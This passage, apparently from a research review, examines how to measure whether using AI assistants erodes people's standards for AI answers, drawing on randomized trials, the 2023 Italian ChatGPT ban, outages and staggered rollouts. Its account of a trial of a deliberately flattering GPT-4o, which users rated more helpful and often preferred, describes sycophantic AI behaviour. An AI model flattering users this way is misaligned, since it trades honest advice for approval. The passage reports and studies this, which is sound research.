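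In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice they had sought, compared with 20% in the control group. The design cannot separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, but other experiments suggest that feedback mattered more. Feedback alone helped a lot in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, while payment alone helped only a little in the film questions.

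Across the three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave classified 73% of the cases as surrender. They inferred this from people's answers and did not observe how closely anyone had read the advice. Someone who examined the explanation and found it convincing therefore counts as having surrendered. So does someone who would have chosen the tempting answer without the assistant, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. This makes the figure a poor estimate of how many people had stopped caring whether the answer was good.

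### Giving up once the help is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomized experiments, with 1,222 people in total, that took the AI away. In the first, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could get an answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and participants faced three more problems alone. The control group worked on all 15 without help. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on the answers.

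The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table gives the results on the final three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

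The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with AI could solve three without knowing any arithmetic. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak solvers probably remained in the AI group.

For the repeat, the researchers chose participants using a test taken before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions the group had already seen, then removed the sidebar so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap in solving shrank but remained significant, while the gap in skipping could have been due to chance. In the reading experiment, the control group had a sidebar of general test tips, and the gap in skipping was significant.

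The results in the repeated fractions experiment also varied with how people had used the AI. The 61% who said they used it mainly to get answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. These groups had performed similarly beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so a difference in motivation could explain both the choice and the result.

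The researchers offer two explanations. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than it used to. They may also miss the chance to struggle with a problem and discover what they can do. A simpler explanation is that the control group had just practised a dozen similar problems. People with less practice would find the final problems harder and might skip more of them for that reason alone. The experiments did not test either of the researchers' explanations against this one.

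Even a real loss of persistence would not show that people had lowered their standard for an assistant's answers. Suppose the graduate student gets used to receiving code in seconds and loses patience with writing her own. She might accept a flawed script because repairing it feels like too much work, or she might demand a better one because she now expects code to work the first time. She has become less persistent either way, but only accepting the flawed script would mean her standard had fallen. Researchers could find out which reaction is more common by giving everyone the same flawed solution at the end of the experiment and letting them use it, fix it or ask for another.

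### Fatigue, demand effects and time

Tired people can seem easier to satisfy. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes nine people who thought aloud while building business software by telling an AI what they wanted. They made 42 remarks that put off a problem, such as "that is fine", and these clustered late in their sessions. Speech filled 71% of the first tenth of a session and 36% of the last. A researcher who compared the start of a session with its end might mistake tiredness for a falling standard. A control group that did equally tiring work without AI and then saw the same test answer would help to separate the two.

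Participants may also do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who sees an AI answer beside a film question may assume she is supposed to use it. Instructions can also discourage participants from using the answers they are given. Jones and colleagues, for example, warned participants that their adviser might not always be correct. One safeguard is to present the test answer in a task that seems unrelated to the earlier ones.

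The tasks limit how far the results apply to ordinary use. Few people care about the colour of a cartoon turtle, and a person who submits a doubtful answer to a ten-cent question might check a tax return line by line. People may demand more when they care about the product. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants who wrote with an AI were almost always dissatisfied with its drafts, and most asked for revisions or revised the drafts themselves.

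None of these single-session experiments shows that a change outlasts the session. In the fraction and reading experiments, participants did the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI, and the researchers say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days. A follow-up a week later would need many participants. With 400 people in each group and about half of them accepting the test answer, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 7 percentage points. Researchers could detect a 10-point difference at the end of the session, but if it faded to 4 points a week later, they could not distinguish it from no difference.

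## Randomized trials lasting weeks or months

To find out whether using an assistant gradually changes what people accept, researchers have to assign people to groups at random and follow them for weeks or months. Comparing people who have an assistant with people who don't is difficult, because most people who might join such a trial already use one and few would give it up for long.

Researchers can randomize other things instead. An employer introducing an assistant can draw lots for who gets access first. Researchers can pay half the participants to use an assistant more, or to stop using it for one kind of task. They can give everyone an assistant, but have it answer some people bluntly and flatter others. They can also send half the participants regular reminders, which they are free to ignore, to use an assistant or to try working without it.

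What a trial can show depends on which groups it compares. If some participants get a flattering assistant and others get a blunt one, the trial can show whether flattery changes what people accept, but not whether using an assistant does, because everyone in the trial uses one.

### Being offered an assistant and using it

In any of these trials, some people will not do what they were assigned to do. This happened in a four-week experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in early 2024, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The experiment included 5,940 recently hired customer service agents, who answered complaints by text chat. Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send a suggestion unchanged, edit it or ignore it. Agents with access used a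 suggestion in about 22% of chats, and 18% of them never used one.

The intention-to-treat effect, or the effect of being assigned the assistant, is the difference in outcomes between everyone who was offered it and everyone who was not. Access raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale.

The effect of actual use is harder to measure. Comparing agents who used the assistant a lot with agents who rarely did would be unfair, because agents with lower ratings before the experiment tended to use it more. Ni and colleagues therefore used the random assignment as an instrument, which is something that changes how much people use the assistant but has no other influence on the outcome. The calculation is roughly

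effect of use = effect of assignment on the outcome ÷ effect of assignment on use.

Dividing 0.042 by 0.22 gives about 0.19, and the fuller calculation by Ni and colleagues gives 0.184 as the estimated effect of going from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them. The estimate applies only to agents who used the assistant because they were offered it, and may not hold for those who ignored it.

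The calculation depends on four conditions. Assignment must be random, it must change how much people use the assistant, it must not make anyone use it less, and it must affect the outcome only through use. The last condition is the hardest to check. Ni and colleagues looked at agents who had access but never used the assistant, and found that access had no significant effect on their results.

A drift study could easily break that last condition. Weekly reminders that AI saves time might make the graduate student more tolerant of rough work even if she never opens the assistant, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that change to use. Neutral wording reduces this risk. If the reminders are weak and raise the share of people who use the assistant by only 10 percentage points, researchers have to divide by 0.1, which makes the margin of error ten times as large.

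Ratings rose at Alibaba, although customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. The service had improved in other ways, such as agents with access identifying the problem about 8% faster, so the higher ratings don't necessarily mean that customers had become easier to satisfy. The customers were also rating human agents, and nobody measured the worst service they would accept.

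The assistant's users were the agents. Over the four weeks, they sent more and more of its suggestions unedited, which could mean that they had learned when to trust it or that they had become less careful. Among the agents with the lowest earlier ratings, the rate of use was 40% when the assistant's diagnosis matched the category the agent finally recorded and 37% when it did not. A mismatch is a rough sign that the assistant was wrong, so these agents were barely selective. Tracking that gap from week to week would show whether they became less so.

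### Three studies of repeated use

The sycophancy study by Ibrahim and colleagues is the largest of the three. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group that only filled in surveys at the start and end. The GPT-4o groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship.

Satisfaction with other people fell slightly. People with the flattering AI scored 5.51 on a seven-point scale, 0.19 points below those with the neutral one. Both groups used AI, so the difference is due to flattery rather than to AI use itself.

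The flattering AI also got higher ratings for helpfulness, but those ratings did not climb over the three weeks. The only rating that rose from session to session was how well people felt the AI understood them. If participants had quickly become easier to please, the helpfulness ratings should have risen too, although fading novelty could have offset the increase. Ibrahim and colleagues do not describe any outcome that measured participants' standards for the assistant's answers, such as the worst advice they would act on.

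A separate experiment came close to a useful test. In it, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with, and about 55% chose the flattering one. If participants in the three-week trial had been offered this choice at both the start and the end, the results could have shown whether weeks of flattery change which kind of answer people want.

*Tailored to you*, the Google DeepMind experiment in which ratings of competence rose in every group, lasted only five days. But Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. After the last conversation, participants had to come up with unusual uses for a household item, and an AI offered ideas, some of them impossible. Participants believed their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers.

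People whose chatbot had personal information about them accepted about as many impossible ideas as people whose chatbot had none. This is the closest any of these studies came to measuring users' standards for an assistant's answers, though some participants may not have realized that an idea was impossible. Participants also did the task only once, after using a chatbot for five days. To detect drift, the researchers would have needed to give the task at the start as well and include a group that did not use a chatbot in between.

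The third study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), was a month-long MIT project on judging news. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, 67 people attended sessions where they judged whether some news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the AI's help. When they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was about 15 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, mainly because they missed more fakes. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that about a quarter of participants felt they were improving even as their performance fell.

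The results are weaker evidence of lost skill than they first appear. Every participant used the AI, so nobody knows how a group without it would have done over the same month. Each person judged only four new items alone after each conversation, so a single mistake lowered their accuracy on that set by 25 percentage points. Accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, did not change significantly over the month, though a lasting loss of skill should have lowered it too. People may instead have been tired after the conversation, or briefly less inclined to think for themselves.

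The study did not measure participants' standards for the assistant's answers either. Participants agreed with the AI more often by week 4, but the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. Agreeing with it was therefore usually right, so the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted more of its mistakes.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports that people later did worse on their own when the AI had given them the answer than when it had asked them questions. The researchers did not assign these styles at random, so people who wanted to think for themselves may have drawn more questions from the AI. A trial that randomizes the style would be a natural next step.

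### Comparing trends between groups

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the sycophancy trial, shows how easy it is to find a spurious difference. It examined 95,405 messages from 1,015 of the participants and counted how often people asked the AI for a judgement or a decision on a personal question ("Should I quit my job?") instead of help in working it out. Such requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one.

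Cheng and colleagues also looked at whether the share rose over the three weeks. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if there were no real trend. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

| Version of the AI | Correlation between time and share of requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Challenging | 0.55 | 0.06 |
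| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The share of decisions people handed over tended to rise in all three groups, but only the trend for the flattering AI is significant. This does not show that flattery has an effect that a neutral AI lacks, because one trend can pass the 0.05 mark and another miss it even if the two do not differ. Cheng and colleagues tested the difference between the trends directly and found no sign of one (p = 0.990).

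The same error could produce a false finding of drift. Suppose acceptance of flawed answers rises by 6 points among people with an assistant and by 4 points among people without one, each with a margin of error of 5 points. Only the first rise is significant. But the difference between the two rises is only 2 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the trial provides no evidence that the assistant made people more accepting.

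### Developers who won't work without AI

METR, which evaluates AI models, has run into a problem that would affect any trial in which some people have to give up AI. Its first trial with software developers went smoothly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one.

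Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand, they had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. But the gap between perception and measurement still matters for studies of satisfaction. Experts using the tools on their own projects were wrong about whether the tools saved time, and users can be just as sincerely wrong about whether an assistant's answers have improved.

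METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first. It now estimated that AI reduced the time needed by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but neither estimate ruled out a 9% slowdown. METR (2026) also considers the estimates unreliable, because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

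The missing developers and tasks were probably those for which AI saved the most time, so METR thinks its estimates are too low. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI. This makes the time savings harder to interpret, since someone who settles for rougher code will finish sooner. Neither trial measured the developers' standards for the AI's answers.

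Researchers can avoid refusals by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A drift study could use this design to randomly give people a stronger or weaker assistant for several months. That would show whether good answers make people more demanding, but not how they would have changed without AI.

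### How refusals bias a trial

People can refuse before or after the researchers assign them to a group, and the consequences differ.

If people refuse to join before being assigned to a group, the groups are still comparable, but the result applies only to people willing to take part. Suppose that months of AI use would make 60 out of 100 people accept 2 percentage points more of the flawed answers they see, and the other 40 accept 8 points more, for an average effect of 4.4 points. If those 40 refuse to join because they depend heavily on AI, the measured effect will be 2 points.

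Refusals after assignment are worse because they can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose half the participants are lenient and accept 70% of flawed answers, the other half are strict and accept 30%, and using AI doesn't change either rate. The group that keeps using AI accepts 50% on average. In the group that has to stop, half the lenient people and a tenth of the strict ones quit the trial, and those who remain accept 44% on average. The researchers would see a gap of 6 points and might wrongly conclude that AI had made people less demanding.

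If strict people were more likely to quit, the bias would be in the opposite direction. Researchers can partly correct for dropout, as they do for users who leave a service, but preventing it is better.

The most important precaution is to keep testing people who break the rules. If the graduate student is supposed to write her code without AI and gives in after a week, she should still judge the test answers in week 12. The researchers can then compare everyone in the groups as originally assigned, and use assignment as an instrumental variable to adjust for the rule-breaking. They should pay her for completing the tests, not for avoiding AI, so that she has no financial reason to lie about using it. They can also make the request easier to accept by asking people to give up AI for only one kind of task, and can enroll only people who agree in advance to either assignment.

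### Choosing what to measure

Even a trial without refusals can miss drift if it measures the wrong thing. The main options respond to different changes.

| Outcome | What a change could mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People have become easier or harder to please | Better answers, or a change in how people use the scale |
| Unaided skill | People have become better or worse at the task | Practice or tiredness |
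| Acceptance of seeded errors | People let more or fewer mistakes through | More or less trust, or knowledge of the subject |
| Time or money spent on a better answer | A better answer has become worth more or less to them | Deadlines, income, or the ability to fix the answer themselves |
| Blind choice between good and mediocre work | People have become better or worse at telling the two apart | A change in taste |

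Unaided skill is the least direct measure of a user's standards. The graduate student may forget how to write a statistical test herself and still insist that the assistant get it right. Blind choice can also miss a drop in standards. She might pick the better of two scripts every time in both January and June, but by June be willing to use the worse one if the better one takes five minutes longer. Detecting that change requires a choice in which she must give up something, such as time, to get the better script.

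Seeded errors come closest to the harm that people worry about. Most answers should still be correct, because if half contain a mistake, participants will soon learn to look for mistakes. The errors should be equally serious and equally easy to spot in every wave. Researchers should keep them out of work that anyone will rely on and explain them to participants after the study.

The sound answers help show whether users have become worse at spotting flaws or more lenient overall. Suppose a group rejects 60% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones in January, but only 40% of the flawed ones in June. If it still rejects 10% of the sound ones, its members have become worse at telling the two apart. If it rejects only 4% of the sound ones, they can tell the difference about as well as before, by the usual statistical measure, but have become more lenient towards all answers. Either a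 lower standard or greater trust in the assistant would cause this second pattern. To distinguish these causes, researchers can point out the flaw and ask whether the person would still use the answer.

### A trial that could find drift or rule it out

The following design uses one kind of task, summarizing long documents, because people at many workplaces need summaries and researchers can easily write good and bad ones. The participants would be office workers who regularly write summaries, sometimes use AI for them, and agree in advance to be assigned to either group.

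For 12 weeks, one group would use an assistant for its summaries and the other would write them without AI. Both groups could use AI for everything else. The researchers would provide the assistant and keep the same model so that its answers did not improve during the trial.

The researchers would test everyone before assignment and again in weeks 4, 8 and 12. Each test would contain eight short summaries, drawn from matched sets of reference answers so that nobody would see the same one twice. Each summary would have a flaw, such as a missing conclusion, which the researchers would point out because people who write their own summaries for 12 weeks may get better at spotting flaws. Participants would then either use the summary as it is or spend four minutes getting it corrected. The main outcome would be the share of summaries that participants use as they are in week 12.

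After week 12, both groups would write summaries without AI for four weeks and take a final test in week 16. If the groups differed in week 12, the final test would show whether the effect faded once people stopped using AI or lasted at least four weeks. People who refused to stop would take the final test too.

The researchers could add seeded errors and blind choices as secondary outcomes, but they should name the main outcome and the main date before the trial begins. Measuring five outcomes on four dates would give them 20 comparisons, and on average one would be significant by chance.

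#### How many people it needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect an effect of 5 percentage points. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 16σ²/δ²,

where δ is the difference between the groups and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much individuals vary. This number gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 20 points after allowing for each person's first test, the trial needs 16 × 400 ÷ 25 = 256 people in each group.

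But some people will break the rules. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second use AI for their summaries, assignment changes use by only 70 percentage points. If using AI has an effect of 5 points, the groups would then differ by only 3.5 points, so the number needed in each group rises to about 523. If 15% of participants drop out, the researchers should recruit about 615 per group, or 1,230 in total. That is slightly fewer than Ibrahim and colleagues had, though their trial was much shorter.

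#### What would count against drift

A result that isn't significant would not rule out drift, because a small or badly run trial can easily miss a real effect. The researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, here 5 points, and check whether the result excludes it. With 523 people left in each group, the margin of error on the effect of use would be about 3.5 points.

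If the estimated effect were a rise of 0.7 points in acceptance, the plausible range would run from −2.8 to 4.2, which would count against drift of 5 points or more over 12 weeks. An estimate of 3 points would be inconclusive, because its range, from −0.5 to 6.5, would include both no change and drift of 5 points or more. An estimate of −6 would mean using the assistant had made people more demanding.

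The researchers would also have to check which group had changed. Most participants would have used AI before the trial, so their standards might already have fallen. A gap could then open because people who stopped using AI became stricter again while those who continued stayed the same. The first test would reveal this. But if people's standards fell during their first months with an assistant and did not recover within 12 weeks without one, neither group would change, and the trial would miss the drift.

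## Bans, outages and staggered rollouts

Many people won't join a trial that might take AI away from them. The 625 ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a randomized two-week experiment, had to be willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. A government ban or a server failure also affects people who would have refused. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment if it changes who has access for reasons unrelated to the outcome they are studying.

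The best-known case began on March 31, 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked users in Italy until April 28. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the regulator gave no warning and was not responding to ChatGPT's economic effects. The timing of the ban should therefore have been unrelated to how well Italians were working that week.

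### Difference-in-differences

Comparing Italians before and during the ban would mix its effect with those of other changes, such as Easter. The usual solution is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a place that kept access from the change in the place that lost it. In the invented example below, the same people in Italy and France judge matched sets of flawed reference answers in March and April. The figures are the share of answers they would use without changes.

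| | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 50% | 47% | −3 points |
| France | 44% | 46% | +2 points |
| Italy's change minus France's | | | −5 points |

The two countries don't need to start at the same level. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the ban, acceptance in Italy would have risen by 2 points, as it did in France. If so, the ban lowered acceptance by 5 points. But if acceptance in Italy would have fallen by 3 points anyway, the ban had no effect.

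Nobody can observe what would have happened in Italy without the ban, so researchers can only test the assumption indirectly. They check whether outcomes in the two countries followed similar trends in the months before the ban. They also run placebo tests, in which they repeat the analysis as if the ban had begun on a different date and should find no effect.

These checks can't detect the effects of other things that happened in Italy at the same time. For example, news coverage of the ban and the regulator's worries might have made Italians warier of AI answers, even if they never used ChatGPT. Recruiting more Italians wouldn't help, because they would all have experienced the same events that April.

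### Three analyses of the Italian ban

Three papers used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. Users save changes to a project as "commits" and propose changes to other people's projects in "pull requests", which the project's owners can merge or reject. GitHub publishes a timestamped record of this activity for public projects.

Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote the first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They replaced it with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues wrote the third, *Beyond Code* (2025).

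| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 8,000 | About 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Main period before the ban | 2 working days | 4 working days | 8 weeks |
| Main period during the ban | 2 working days | 4 working days | 4 weeks |
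| Main measure of output | Whether a user released software that day | Whether a user produced anything that day | Number of commits, pull requests and new projects that week |
| Main result | Releases fell by about 50% in one group | Less experienced users produced more | Output fell by 6.4% overall and 15.2% among novices |

The 50% fall in the first paper is small in absolute terms. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing software on a given day dropped by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%, and recovered within days. Three other measures of their activity did not change significantly, and neither did any of the four measures for users who listed no organization. One significant result out of eight could easily be chance.

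In their later paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky classed users as less experienced if they had opened their accounts in 2017 or later. During the ban, the share of these users who produced something on a given day rose by about 1.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 23.4%. Experienced users' overall output did not change significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that losing ChatGPT helped beginners because it had been giving them code with errors they could not recognize. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT might have been a distraction.

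They measured quality by the share of a user's pull requests that project owners merged. Among less experienced users, this "merge ratio" rose by 1.2 percentage points. But the average ratio was only 2.6%, apparently because a day with no completed pull requests counted as zero. The share of users who had any code merged on a given day also rose by 1.2 points. So the ratio may have risen because more people had code merged, not because owners accepted a larger share of the code they reviewed.

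One placebo test is another reason for caution. When Kreitmeir and Raschky pretended the ban had begun a week early, the merge ratio of less experienced Italians fell by 0.6 points relative to users elsewhere. The drop could be chance, but the week before the ban may also have been unusually bad, in which case part of the later rise was a return to normal.

Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for novices, whom they defined as the quarter of users with the newest accounts. Novices' output fell by 15.2% during the ban, while more experienced users' output did not change significantly. In the four weeks after the ban, novices still produced about 8.5% less than before it, although this result is only weakly significant.

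The estimates for all users vary a lot from week to week. Output was down by 7.9% in the first week of the ban, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. Only the first figure is significant at the 5% level.

### How the same ban could raise and lower output

The length of the studies doesn't fully explain the conflict. When Bonabi and colleagues used only the first week of the ban, they still found an 8.7% fall in output across all users. But they didn't report this figure for novices, and their first week included the weekend and Good Friday, which Kreitmeir and Raschky left out.

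How each team measured output may matter more. Suppose a novice makes 10 commits on each of two days in a week before the ban, then 4 on each of three days in a week during it. A yes-or-no measure of daily activity shows an improvement because she is active on more days, but a weekly count shows a 40% drop because her commits fell from 20 to 12.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also analysed the number of actions per day and still found a rise for less experienced users. But they used the logarithm of one plus the count, which gives less weight to very busy days. By that measure, the novice's total rises from 4.80 to 4.83. Bonabi and colleagues estimate the percentage change in the average count, which gives busy days much more weight.

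The groups also differ. The "less experienced" half of users in the 2024 paper includes people who had been on GitHub for six years, many of whom would not count as novices in *Beyond Code*. The ban could have helped people with a few years' experience while hurting beginners, though neither paper tests this.

The estimate from Bonabi and colleagues is probably more reliable for total output, because they compared the ban with eight earlier weeks instead of four days. But it is weak evidence about standards. A novice might make fewer commits because she is stuck, or because she now insists on understanding each change before saving it.

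The merge ratio comes closer to measuring acceptance, but project owners decide what to merge, and those in Italy had also lost access to ChatGPT. If owners merge more, the code may have improved or the owners may have become less strict.

Research on financial markets has the same limitation. According to *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), analysts' forecasts became less accurate during the ban, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened. Both are measures of performance and don't show whether the analysts would have settled for a worse forecast.

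### Getting around the ban

Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a connection appear to come from another country. Others may have used Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for VPNs and use of Tor rose after the ban. They thought programmers had released less software partly because they were busy finding ways around the ban.

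Evasion shrinks a ban's measured effect, just as noncompliance does in a randomized trial. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat their later estimates as a lower bound, and note that many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor. Bonabi and colleagues analyzed the first week partly because they expected few people to have started using a VPN by then. But Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that Italians reacted within days, so even the first week probably included some evasion.

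The papers disagree about which other assistants Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Europe yet, and that Bard arrived there in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024.

Both agree that GitHub Copilot, which completed code as people typed, was still available. To find out whether people had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. Switching to Copilot would make the drop smaller in the first group, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

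### Outages

Outages happen much more often than bans, and users get no warning. In one study of the American stock market, trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level while ChatGPT was down, according to Singapore Management University, where some of the researchers work. SUFE's *Generative AI and the stock market* adds that the study covered eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours.

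Outages are not always independent of what people are doing, because heavy use may crash a service, perhaps after important news that also changes how people work. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared each of 21 ChatGPT outages with the same times of day on the five previous trading days. This accounts for ordinary busy hours but not for an unusually busy day.

Other services may fail at the same time as the assistant, so the trading study checked news reports for such failures. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 that disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. Someone who accepted a rough draft that day might have done so because the website they would have used to check it was down.

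Today, users can switch to another assistant when theirs fails. A ChatGPT outage may therefore show the effect of losing a preferred assistant rather than of losing AI altogether. Researchers would need to record who switched, and to which assistant.

*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) examines how Reddit users reacted to a ChatGPT outage in December 2024. They expressed frustration and anxiety, and some made jokes. But people can be upset about losing a tool whether their standards for its answers are high or low.

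#### Customer support without suggestions

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, used outages of a few minutes or hours to find out what workers had learned from an assistant. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company as the company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies to customers.

When the tool was working, the agents' chats were about 10% to 15% shorter than before they had it. During outages, they were still 15% to 25% shorter. The improvement during outages was small for agents who had had access for one month and larger for those with three months' access. It appeared among agents who had followed many of the tool's suggestions from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

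The agents may have learned better ways to handle problems, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest. But outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have had different problems during outages. The researchers also couldn't tell whether individual chats had solved the customer's problem, so chats could also have become shorter because agents had become content with quick, incomplete replies.

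#### Four days without AI

Oh and colleagues asked frequent users in South Korea to stop using language models for four working days, keep a diary and then give an interview. They analysed data from ten people, after excluding one who had not followed the rules.

Participants reported lower standards for their own reading and writing while they were without the assistant. One, who usually had ChatGPT revise English emails to a professor, decided during the study that the English didn't have to be perfect. Others put off tasks or gave up on them.

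This is almost the reverse of the usual worry about AI. Without ChatGPT, improving an email took more work, so the participant settled for a worse one. By the definition used here, the participant lowered their standard for that email, but their sense of what is good enough may not have changed for long, since polishing an email would again take seconds once ChatGPT came back.

Some participants also said they tended to accept the assistant's output without working through each step, and that they understood their work better without it. That could mean they had been too lenient before. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers had chosen people who depended heavily on language models. They also didn't ask participants to judge the same piece of work before, during and after the four days.

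### Staggered rollouts

Employers, schools and governments often introduce an assistant to one group at a time. Researchers can then compare people who already have it with people who are still waiting. If a lottery sets the order, the comparison is a randomized trial. More often, managers start with the most enthusiastic teams, or people decide for themselves when to begin.

A common analysis can give badly wrong results even when the groups are otherwise identical. Suppose pupils at two schools start with the same standards, and only an assistant changes them. School A gets the assistant in the second term and School B in the third. The assistant raises the share of flawed answers that pupils accept by 4 percentage points in their first term of use, and by a total of 10 points by their second.

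| | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A, assistant from term 2 | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| School B, assistant from term 3 | 50% | 50% | 54% |

Between the first and second terms, acceptance rises by 4 points in School A and not at all in School B, which gives the correct first-term effect of 4 points. Between the second and third terms, it rises by 4 points in School B but by 6 in School A. If researchers use School A as the comparison group, they will conclude that the assistant made School B's pupils 2 points less accepting.

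A standard regression that adjusts for school and term takes the average of these two results, giving an estimated effect of 1 point. The true average effect, over all the terms in which a school had the assistant, is 6 points. A gradual fall in standards produces this error because the early group is still changing when researchers use it as a benchmark.

The solution is to compare each group only with groups that haven't started yet. Quispe and Xu (2026) did this in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* for 5,346 GitHub users who began using Claude Code between April 2025 and January 2026. In the month of their first recorded use, developers worked in about 2.5 more programming languages than expected. Their earlier average was 0.9.

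But even the right comparison group doesn't show why people started using an assistant when they did. Quispe and Xu point out that a developer may install Claude Code because she has just decided to write something in an unfamiliar language, so they call their result an association. A study of standards would have the same problem if people adopted an assistant when a deadline was approaching and they were already willing to accept rougher work.

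The method also stops working once the last group gets access. If every school has the assistant within six months, researchers have no comparison group for measuring the effects of a year's use.

#### Which suggestions workers accept

The rollout studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues provides some information about acceptance, because they recorded how often agents used the tool's suggestions or wrote something very similar, which averaged 38%. Among the third of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, the rate started below 20% and had risen by more than half by the fifth month. The increase also appeared when the researchers followed the same agents over time, so sceptics leaving does not fully explain it.

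The most skilled agents increased their use of the tool as quickly as everyone else, but having it slightly reduced both the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have stopped taking the time to write a better reply when an adequate one was already on the screen.

This is one of the more suggestive workplace findings, since agents with lower standards would settle for adequate replies. But the agents may have overestimated the suggestions, or thought that the time saved was worth a small loss of quality. The researchers would have needed both an independent audit of the suggestions and the agents' own opinions of them to distinguish these explanations.

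### Measuring standards when access changes

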